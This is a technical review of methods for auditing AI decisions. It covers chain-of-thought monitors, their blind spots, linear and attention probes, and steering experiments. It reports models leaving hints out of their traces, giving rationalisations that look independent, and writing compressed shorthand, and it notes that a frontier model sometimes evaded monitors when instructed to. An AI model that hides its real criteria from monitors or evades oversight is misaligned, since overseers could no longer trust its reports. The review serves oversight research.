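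Young also searched for keywords about the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the numbers don't establish this. A keyword search also counts cases where a model notes a hint and sets it aside, and a final answer is usually much shorter than the trace, so it leaves out most of what the trace contains. It is safer to conclude that an auditor who reads only the final explanation will miss many hints that the trace mentions.

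How often a model acknowledges a cue can also depend on the kind of cue. In work by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An acknowledgement rate measured on professors' suggestions may therefore not hold for religion or formal English. An auditor should measure the rate on discordant pairs for the criterion being audited, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

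### Can a trace omit the hint and still be faithful?

Researchers usually call a trace *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and many have taken the omission of a hint as proof that a trace is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a trace may simply be incomplete, because a model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, and any readable account of it has to leave things out.

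They tested three small instruction-tuned models on reasoning questions with hints that were attributed to a professor, placed in metadata, or given as black squares marking an option. The standard test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and for up to 60% in one. In another, they made the model unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its direct answer changed. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that changed the direct answer when unlearned.

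These results show that the text often contributes to the answer, but not that it names the cause. An applicant's religion might lead a loan model to write a harsh paragraph about debt, and that paragraph might then lead it to reject the application. Deleting the paragraph would change the verdict, so the trace would pass the test with the three dots, but a reader would still learn nothing about the role of religion. Zaman and Srivastava report that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the trace. This supports their claim that traces are more than decoration, but such cases are especially difficult for a monitor because the text transmits the criterion's influence without naming it.

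Their other argument rests on repeated sampling. If omission is a matter of brevity, then more attempts should eventually produce a trace that mentions the hint. For each question they drew 128 samples, kept the n whose answer switched to the hinted option, and counted the c that acknowledged the hint. The chance that a random selection of k contains at least one acknowledgement is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

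where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference for any model.

A value of 0.9 is compatible with a low rate of acknowledgement per trace. If every trace had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 traces would contain at least one acknowledgement with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An auditor who reads one trace per decision, as most do, would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The score also rises with k whenever the chance is above zero, so the rise alone doesn't show whether an account is incomplete or misleading. Zaman and Srivastava respond that the flat curves for metadata and black squares make the measure informative. Those curves do show that some cues almost never appear in the text,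 however many traces one samples.

Sampling several traces per case is still useful for an auditor if the monitor makes few false alarms. With 16 traces per case and independent errors, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of traces would raise at least one false alarm in 56% of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace isn't proven unfaithful because it fails to mention a hint, and they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Much of the dispute is about what "faithful" should mean. Someone looking for decision criteria doesn't need to settle it, because a monitor that looks for citations misses an omitted criterion under either definition. The acknowledgement rate is therefore best read as a ceiling on detection. If traces cite a criterion in 25% of the cases where it changed the verdict, the monitor can catch at most 25% of those cases.

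### Omission, rationalisation and compressed reasoning

Traces can obscure a criterion in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies. OpenAI's system card includes examples of each in its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Omission* means that the trace lacks the evidence, often because it is short or empty, so the monitor correctly reports finding nothing. Comparing traces of similar length can reveal omission caused by short traces. Astra's traces were harder to monitor than Sol's on several tests, including a coding task with no legitimate solution, but the gap largely closed among longer traces. Asking for more reasoning may therefore help, although Chen and colleagues found that long traces can also leave out the hints.

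With *rationalisation*, the trace is complete and readable, but it contains reasons for the verdict other than the real ones, as in the loan case. A monitor will usually class such a trace as clean with confidence, because nothing looks missing. In one of OpenAI's tests, which apparently adds a patient's opinion to a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The gap between Astra and Sol persisted among longer traces. Rationalisation is the main reason a trace monitor can't replace counterfactual pairs, because only a comparison with the unchanged question reveals the influence.

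On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did, even though its traces were less revealing. Young's keyword search, by contrast, found far more mentions in traces than in answers. Neither traces nor answers are reliably more revealing, so a monitor should see both.

*Compressed reasoning* leaves the evidence in the trace, but in a private shorthand. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, found its traces more compressed than those of earlier OpenAI models. They were generally understandable but contained more phrases with unclear meaning, though more context would probably explain some of them. Monitors tend to give unstable answers on such text, and human annotators will disagree over the labels. Legibility scores should also fall, which doesn't happen with rationalisation.

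Some errors that seem to come from the trace actually come from the monitor or the labels. OpenAI's researchers read the misses on a test of whether the model asks for consent before acting, and most occurred because the monitor and the grader disagreed about what required consent. On the impossible coding task, the monitor raised false alarms about Sol because Sol's traces described suspicious shortcuts that it later undid. Reading a sample of the errors is the only way to tell whether to fix the monitor, the labels or what we expect of the trace.

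### Frontier models in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could hardly shape their traces on request, and presented this as reassuring. Within six months, that finding no longer held for Astra. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their traces. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. An auditor can infer less from what a trace leaves out when the model can shape the trace more easily.

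Astra's traces, alone or combined with its actions, also scored lower than Sol's on monitorability at most lengths. Its actions alone were easier to interpret than Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative traces, and notes that Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing a trace, can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

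The model's architecture may have contributed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, writes that part of Astra reportedly uses *recurrent depth*. In a standard model, each activation passes through every layer once, and further reasoning requires writing more tokens. A recurrent model can send an activation through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its computation happens without producing text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

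OpenAI's later research partly supports both sides. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November with Pachocki among its authors, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over the trace. The researchers consider these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, they also noted that models with more control over their traces were not always better at getting past monitors.

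Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to avoid detection. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a later system card in which OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as even better at evading monitors in some tests.

OpenAI maintains that traces remain worth reading. In its tests, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave visible evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the trace. Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but uses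 more compute.

This reassurance applies only to tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning. Even models much weaker than Astra can probably screen a résumé or a loan application without doing so. For these verdicts, the mention of a criterion in the trace is a good reason to test it, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the criterion played no part.

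## Training a linear probe for a criterion

A linear probe can detect a criterion that the reasoning trace never cites. The probe nearly always scores well on examples that resemble its training data, but telling what it has detected is much harder. What it detects depends mostly on choices researchers make before fitting it.

### What the label means

A positive label should mean one thing that a person can check. For a loan application, "the text says that the applicant belongs to a minority religion" meets this standard. Moral judgement, the subject of several probing studies from 2026, is harder to label. A question can be "rule-based" because it mentions a rule, because the scenario involves one, or because the model answers by applying one. A person can check whether the question mentions a rule by reading it, but an auditor wants to know whether the model applies the rule, and a label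 that describes only the input can't show that.

Benchmarks often label each question with the correct answer, which is easily confused with the model's verdict. If a model answers 61% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its verdicts differ from the correct answers on the other 39%, so a probe trained to predict either will predict the other poorly.

### Which examples to compare

Suppose that the criterion and the verdict each add their own vector to the activation. The difference between the average positive and the average negative example is then

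μ₊ − μ₋ = Δ_criterion + (p₊ − p₋) Δ_verdict

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples with a favourable verdict. If 80% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones have favourable verdicts, half of the verdict's vector ends up in the supposed criterion direction. Counterfactual pairs avoid most of this because each application appears once with the criterion and once without it. An effect the size of the religion effect in the loan audit, 3.7 percentage points, would let in only 0.037 of the verdict's vector.

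The choice of negative examples can also create a pattern that isn't in the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and compared their directions by cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. As a control, it did the same for six unrelated non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The average cosine between the non-moral directions was 0.013 when every positive sentence had its own matched neutral sentence, but 0.53 when all six probes used the same 40 neutral sentences.

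An auditor could easily repeat this mistake by comparing applications that mention religion, gender or ethnicity with a single set of plain applications. The three directions would probably look alike, and the auditor might report a shared "demographic" direction that reflects only the presence of an extra sentence.

### Which token and layer to read

Attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, so a probe on the sentence about religion can detect that sentence, but not how the model uses it after reading the applicant's income later in the prompt. Most studies therefore probe the last token of the prompt, where information from the whole case is available and the model is about to answer. However, a probe can also predict the verdict from this token before the model has reasoned, which makes the criterion hard to separate from the emerging verdict.

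Averaging over all tokens is the usual alternative. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on whether an answer satisfies a written requirement. The last-token probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.834 and the averaged one 0.761. (F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the probe finds, and macro-F1 averages this over both labels.)

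Researchers should choose the layer on validation examples that they use neither for training nor for the final test. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, ranked layers by the Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between the two groups' average scores with the spread inside each group:

J = (m₊ − m₋)² / (s₊² + s₋²)

Here m is a group's average probe score and s² is its variance. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(√J), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Qwen2.5-7B, J peaked at 5.58 at layer 10 of 28, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. By layer 15, J had fallen below 1, which corresponds to an AUC below about 0.84.

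Picking the best layer on the test set inflates the probe's measured accuracy, especially when the set is small. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes all reached 100%, but each score comes from the best of 16 layers, tested on at most 16 sentences. He notes that even a single perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

### Two ways to fit the direction

The *difference of means* subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one:

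d = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new activation h is d · h, and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. *Logistic regression* instead models the probability of a positive label:

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

It chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + e^−y(w · h + b))

where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The sum penalises confident mistakes and ‖w‖² penalises large weights. A larger C gives more importance to fitting the examples.

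A small example shows how the two can differ. Take two scenarios, each with a rule-framed and a consequence-framed question, and a model whose activations have two numbers:

| Scenario | Consequence-framed | Rule-framed |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| B | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |

The rule-framed average is (4, 2) and the consequence-framed average is (2, 2), so d = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (3, 2), which puts the threshold at 2 × 3 = 6. The rule-framed question about A and the consequence-framed question about B both score 6. The difference of means can't separate them because changing the scenario moves the first number as much as changing the framing does.

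The weights w = (2, −2) with b = −2 separate the questions completely. Both rule-framed questions score 2, for a probability of 0.88, and both consequence-framed questions score −2, for a probability of 0.12. The second number in each activation vector depends only on the scenario, so subtracting it from the first removes the scenario's influence. The weights learned by logistic regression approach this direction as C grows. When C is close to zero, they point along the difference of means, so the probe's direction depends on C as well as on the choice of method.

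A direction that classifies better can be worse for steering. Adding the difference of means, d = (2, 0), to either consequence-framed activation produces exactly its rule-framed twin, but adding a multiple of the logistic direction, (2, −2), never does. This is because logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates the two framings, which can differ from the change between them. Real activations are less regular than these, but the example is a good reason to try the difference of means for interventions, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender.

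On real data the two methods can give considerably different directions. Reblitz-Richardson fitted both to the same 32 pairs per moral concern and found cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between their directions, an angle of about 45 degrees. A third method, which uses the main axis of variation among the paired differences, gave directions that classified poorly. He also refitted the logistic probes on 200 random resamples of the pairs. In the middle and late layers of the smaller model, the average cosine between the resampled directions and the original was above 0.8 in nearly every case. In the early layers, many of the averages were lower.

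### When a word accompanies the criterion

A *confound* is a feature that varies together with the criterion in the training data. Suppose every rule-based question in the training data contains the word "rule" and no other question does. Let the first number of an activation be 1 for a rule-based question and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 3 when the word "rule" appears and 0 otherwise. The rule-based questions have activation (1, 3) and the others have activation (0, 0), so d = (1, 3) and the threshold is 5.

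A new question based on a duty, but without the word "duty", is at (1, 0) and scores 1, so the probe classes it as consequence-based. A question about outcomes that happens to mention a rule is at (0, 3) and scores 9, so the probe classes it as rule-based. The probe misclassifies both questions, although it classified all its training data correctly.

The remedy is to *cross* the two features by including all four combinations in equal numbers. The rule-based questions then average (1, 1.5) and the others (0, 1.5), so the word cancels out of their difference, d = (1, 0). This *2×2 factorial design* removes only the confound that it crosses with the criterion.

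### Crossing framing with the verdict

Shi applied this design to moral questions, varying the framing and whether the correct answer was permissive or prohibitive. A typical rule-framed question begins "Given the social rule that" and states a norm, while a typical consequence-framed one begins "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The scenarios came from the ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101 datasets, and the training set had 180 examples for each of the four combinations of framing and answer. Shi then fitted one logistic probe for the framing and one for the answer, at the last token of the prompt, in three instruction-tuned models.

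The correlations between the probes' scores and the labels came out as the design intended:

| Model | Layer | Framing probe with framing | Framing probe with answer | Answer probe with answer | Between the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

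On Qwen, both probes also classified all 240 held-out benchmark questions correctly. Shi concludes that the models represent framing and judgement separately rather than on one scale of strictness.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Shi calculated them on the 720 training examples, whose activations have at least 3,584 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any assignment of labels. A probe fitted to random labels, balanced against the answer in the same way, would probably also correlate strongly with its own labels and hardly at all with the answer. The same correlations on the held-out questions would be more convincing. Shi also describes the directions as perpendicular, but uncorrelated scores don't imply this, because the correlation depends on how the activations are spread as well as on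 the angle between the directions.

Qwen answered only 61.3% of the questions correctly, yet the answer probe recovered the correct answer every time. The model may encode the answer but fail to use it, or the probe may have found a regularity in how the benchmark writers phrase acceptable and unacceptable acts. Shi tested word-only classifiers on the framing but not on the answer, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

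### What happens with new wording

The design crosses framing with the answer but not with the wording, so the wording remains a confound. To measure it, Shi trained classifiers that see only word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and also wrote a simple detector that looks for chosen keywords. She tested all of them on the benchmark and on 32 newly written questions that avoid the benchmark's phrasing:

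| Classifier | Benchmark | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |

Word-count classifiers also scored perfectly on the benchmark, so the probe's perfect score is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. On the new questions, the probe got 19 of 32 right, and guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Shi reports that the probe beat the best word-count classifier by 0.156, but that figure is for the classifier that counts word pairs. The one that counts single words did better, and the probe beat it by only 0.094, or three questions. Keyword matching got five more questions right than the probe, because the wording of a question has to indicate its framing somehow and some of the keywords remained after the rewriting.

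Shi also trained the framing probe on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. The probe scored 1.000 on Social Chemistry, 1.000 on the commonsense part of ETHICS, 0.900 on Moral Stories and 0.517 on the deontology part of ETHICS. The two perfect scores may have been easier to reach than they seem, because each of those sources may contain only one framing. The probe would then not have had to separate the two framings within either source. Shi acknowledges that the source partly predicts the framing, and the printed examples from Social Chemistry are all rule-framed, while those from the commonsense part are all consequence-framed.

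In the deontology part, both versions begin with the same excuse and differ only at the end. The rule-framed version asks whether the excuse justifies "setting aside the applicable moral rule", and the other asks whether the circumstances make the act acceptable "despite the general prohibition". Neither mentions outcomes, so a human reader might not tell them apart either. Shi points out that the direction fitted without the deontology data still has a cosine of 0.835 with the full direction, but this is expected because the two share about three quarters of their training data.

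The most important result for an auditor is that, on neutral prompts with neither framing, the probe's score did not correlate with the style of reasoning the model chose (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). These figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result gives no evidence that the probe detects when a model decides by rules. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of the question.

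### Steering along the framing direction

Shi next added the framing direction to Qwen's activations at the last prompt token. She measured the effect on the log-odds of an approving answer:

LD = log P("acceptable" or "yes") − log P("unacceptable" or "no")

At a strength of 40, the framing direction shifted LD by 1.715 on average, regardless of sign. Two random vectors of the same length shifted it by 0.778 and 0.640. The framing direction affected the verdict more than either random vector did, though two vectors give little idea of how much random directions vary. Removing the direction at layer 10 had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on it.

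The sign of the direction's effect is less clear. For rule-framed questions with a permissive answer, at layer 10 and strength 60, Shi reports a shift of +2.025 in the main steering results but −1.084 in the layer comparison, and does not explain the difference. She also observes that the positive direction raised approval in all four cells, which would make it partly a direction for approval.

To rule out a general push towards approval, Shi used ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences point to opposite answers. Steering corrected the model's answers to three of the ten rule-framed questions, raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7, and changed none of its answers to the ten consequence-framed ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time. The model was also already confident in its answers to the consequence-framed questions, as Shi acknowledges,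 so even a general push towards approval might not have changed them.

Finally, Shi argues that the two directions are separate because the order of applying them matters less than it does for random pairs. The order effect fell at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, not the reported p < 0.0001.

### Ethical frameworks as separate directions

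*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) trained one logistic probe for each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense) and tested it on the other four. The study covered six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored up to 95% on their own part. The deontology probe scored 67% on virtue, while the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice and was often confident when wrong. Xu and colleagues take this unevenness as proof that the models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad.

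The labels mean different things in different parts of the dataset, so they do not support that conclusion. In the virtue part, the label indicates whether a behaviour reflects a named trait, so a cruel act paired with "cruel" is labelled yes. In the utilitarian part, it indicates whether option A or option B is the more pleasant scenario. Transfer between such tasks would be uneven even if the model had a single good–bad direction.

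They also measured how strongly the deontology and utilitarian probes disagree about a scenario:

conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

With p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6 and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The models' answers varied more across ten samples when the conflict was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Xu and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios, and they warn that it might cause both the conflict and the variation.

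Their follow-up checks gave stronger reasons to doubt the probes. When they paraphrased the test scenarios, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their predictions on the original wording. When they steered along the probe directions, the model's preference between A and B changed but its ethical accuracy did not improve. The probes may have partly learned the answer letter, since all the prompts ended with a choice between A and B and the paper describes randomising the order of the options only for utilitarianism. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order throughout.

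Reblitz-Richardson controlled the comparison texts more carefully. The directions for his six moral concerns had an average cosine of about 0.26, against 0.013 for the non-moral concepts, so the moral directions do have something in common. He did not test emotionally charged sentences without moral content, so the common element may be emotional charge rather than morality. When he derived the directions again from a separate set of 30 published moral vignettes, they had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the originals. Some of that mismatch is noise, because each concern had only five vignettes, but neither version should be treated as the definitive direction for care or loyalty.

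The studies seem to disagree over whether moral concepts are separate or entangled, but they measured different contrasts. Shi compared two ways of asking about an act, Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers within each dataset, and Reblitz-Richardson compared moral with neutral sentences. None of them labelled what the model based its verdict on.

### When the prompt names the criterion

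Sometimes the criterion is stated in the prompt, as when an LLM judge is given each requirement of its rubric. A probe can then test whether the model's activations indicate that the answer satisfies the requirement. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting this judgement from the same Qwen3 models: letting the model write "yes" or "no", comparing the probabilities of the two words, and training a logistic probe on the last token's activations. GPT-4o, a larger model, supplied the labels.

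On a set of science questions, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Model size | Written verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only the probe was right on 33.0% of the 4,518 decisions, and only the written verdict was right on 7.8%. Xie and colleagues conclude that small models encode a judgement that they fail to express.

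Part of the gap comes from calibration. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were far too lenient, with false approvals in 33.7% of decisions and false rejections in 4.2%. The probe could correct such a bias because it was trained on labelled data and its threshold was tuned on the development set. The token-probability method used a fixed threshold, approving whenever "yes" was more likely than "no". Tuning that threshold too, or comparing AUCs, would show how much of the gap is due to a bias towards "yes". On a second dataset with more uniform rubrics, the gap was smaller, and fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write verdicts raised its accuracy to 0.902, above the probe's 0.875.

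The probe may also rely on the rubric's wording, as Bagaria and colleagues' rubric-only classifier did. Xie and colleagues' probe already reached a macro-F1 of 0.738 after the first layer, where the model can have done little to compare the answer with the requirement. A rubric-only baseline would show how much of the 0.835 depends on the answer.

Xie and colleagues first tested the probe on reference answers and answers by Qwen3-4B. When they added answers to the same questions by two other models, the unchanged probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from about 84% to 74.6%. The old answers still made up half of the enlarged set, so agreement on the new ones must have been about 65%. The written verdicts also did worse on the enlarged set than on the original, and much worse than the probe on both.

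Xie and colleagues then used each of the four probes as the reward for training another model. The 8-billion probe was the most accurate on the fixed test set but produced the worst model. In a sample from late in training, it gave nearly every answer the maximum score, which left the model little to learn from. The 1.7-billion probe still distinguished between answers and produced the best model. A probe's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how it will score answers from a model trained to maximise that score.

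### Tests for a criterion probe

An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed most of the problems above, because the test examples shared their sources and templates with the training data. The following tests take little compute once the activations are available.

| Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the words alone | If it matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary |
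| Leave out one source and test on it | The probe depends on a source's style or template, or the label means something different there |
| Test on newly written phrasings | The probe has learned the training phrases, and its output on real cases is unreliable |
| Train on shuffled labels | If it still beats guessing on held-out examples, information is leaking between the training and test sets |
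| Test on counterfactual pairs with the same verdict | If the score doesn't change with the criterion, the probe may be reading the verdict |
| Refit on resampled examples | If the direction swings widely, there is too little data to interpret it or steer with it |

Researchers can test a probe with random labels in two ways. If they shuffle the labels example by example, a sound probe should score at chance on held-out data. A stricter test, based on the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, assigns a random label to each recurring item, such as a norm or a template, and keeps it the same in the training and test sets. A high score then shows that the probe can succeed by recognising items, so an equally high score on the real labels is weak evidence that it detects the criterion. Xu and colleagues skipped random labels because they considered their paraphrase and steering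 checks more informative. Those checks did reveal more specific faults, but a random-label test needs no new text and could have revealed a problem earlier.

The test on new phrasings also needs enough questions. With 32 questions, as in Shi's study, a probe has to get at least 22 right to make guessing an unlikely explanation. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing takes about 200 questions.

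## Comparing the written reasoning with the decision inside the model

A trace monitor and a probe can support different accounts of the same decision. When a model rejects a loan application, the monitor may find that the written reasoning carefully weighs income against debt, while a probe predicts the rejection from activations computed before the model wrote anything. Researchers compare the two to learn whether the reasoning helped produce the decision.

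### Predicting the verdict from an unfinished trace

To make the comparison, researchers take a finished trace with a known verdict and choose a series of points from the last token of the prompt to the end of the trace. At each point, they predict the verdict from what came before it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this in three ways. A verdict probe used the activations up to that point. *Forced answering* cut the trace off there and prompted the same model to answer immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the text so far and gave either the answer the text pointed to or a response that the text didn't yet indicate one. Without the second option, the monitor might have solved the question itself, so its success would not have depended on the trace.

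If the probe is usually right at a point where the monitor usually isn't, the text lags behind the activations. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. Most of them work at Goodfire, whose summary, *Reasoning Theater*, adds that the word describes a mismatch, not an intention to deceive.

An ordinary linear probe is a poor tool for the middle of a trace. It uses one token's activation, and a word such as "the" halfway through a sentence need not carry any information about the verdict. On multiple-choice exam questions, single-token probes never exceeded 31.85% accuracy, according to Goodfire, and guessing would score 25%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an *attention probe*, which combines all the tokens so far and learns which of them to weight most. In its simplest form, it computes

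score = Σ aₜ (w · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, w is an ordinary probe direction, and q is a second learned vector that determines each token's weight aₜ. The best attention probe reached 87.98%, averaged over all positions. A linear probe can still work well at the last token of the prompt, because it always reads the same position.

### Before the first word of reasoning

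Cox and colleagues used this position for their five instruction-tuned models. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they also replaced the trace with either dots or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models, and the gain in accuracy is the average across them.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
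|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before reasoning, and that the probes do best where reasoning helps least. The first two tasks fit the second conclusion well, but the sports task fits it less well. Reasoning helped about as much there as on logical deduction, yet the probes did considerably better on the sports task.

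Changing the reasoning trace can change an answer even when a probe accurately predicts that answer before the reasoning starts. On the sports task, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of the sampled answers changed when dots replaced the trace. A misleading trace also changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms, a task with some of the best probes. The reverse happened on logical deduction, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed none of its answers although the probe's AUC was only 0.707. That model could evidently reach its answers from the question alone, but the probe couldn't read them reliably from the last prompt token.

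Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the verdict by adding it to the activations at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding perpendicular random vectors of the same length. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mostly because random vectors flipped fewer of their answers. The random-vector test included questions the models had originally got wrong. Those answers presumably flip more easily, so including them probably made the measured difference smaller.

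### Invented premises

Steering often changed the models' reasoning along with the verdict. In one trace, steering towards "plausible" led the model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, a model read that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, inferred the reverse, and concluded that Ada had won.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped cases by asking whether the trace contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. Their check on the judge's consistency used a random sample of 200:

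| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one premise false | 47 | 108 |

When the judge classified the same 200 traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. The 47 traces with a false premise and a valid conclusion are the clearest rationalisations, because the invented premise supports the new verdict. The 108 traces with a false premise and an invalid conclusion are more likely to reflect damage to the model's reasoning, and their share grew as the steering got stronger.

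Cox and colleagues argue that in the 40 traces with true premises and the wrong conclusion, the verdict did not depend on the written reasoning. That may be right, but the vector also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may only have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" as it wrote the answer. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the vector off before the answer.

### Tool calls in two reasoning models

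*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool. A *tool* is an outside program that a model can use, such as a weather service. The study tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. Each case contains a user's request and a list of available tools, which may be empty or contain no suitable tool.

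Before the first reasoning token, logistic probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by the end. The early probe and the probe at the end of the trace made the same prediction in over 80% of cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty as the model starts to reason, but it could also come from the choice of token. Their probes read single tokens, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes do badly in the middle of a trace even when an attention probe can predict the answer. An attention probe on the tool decisions would help distinguish the two explanations.

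For steering, they added or subtracted the difference of means between activations before "tool" and "no tool" decisions. The flip rates below come from 100 cases per direction that they had kept out of the training data:

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Flipped to no tool (%) | Flipped to tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
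| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

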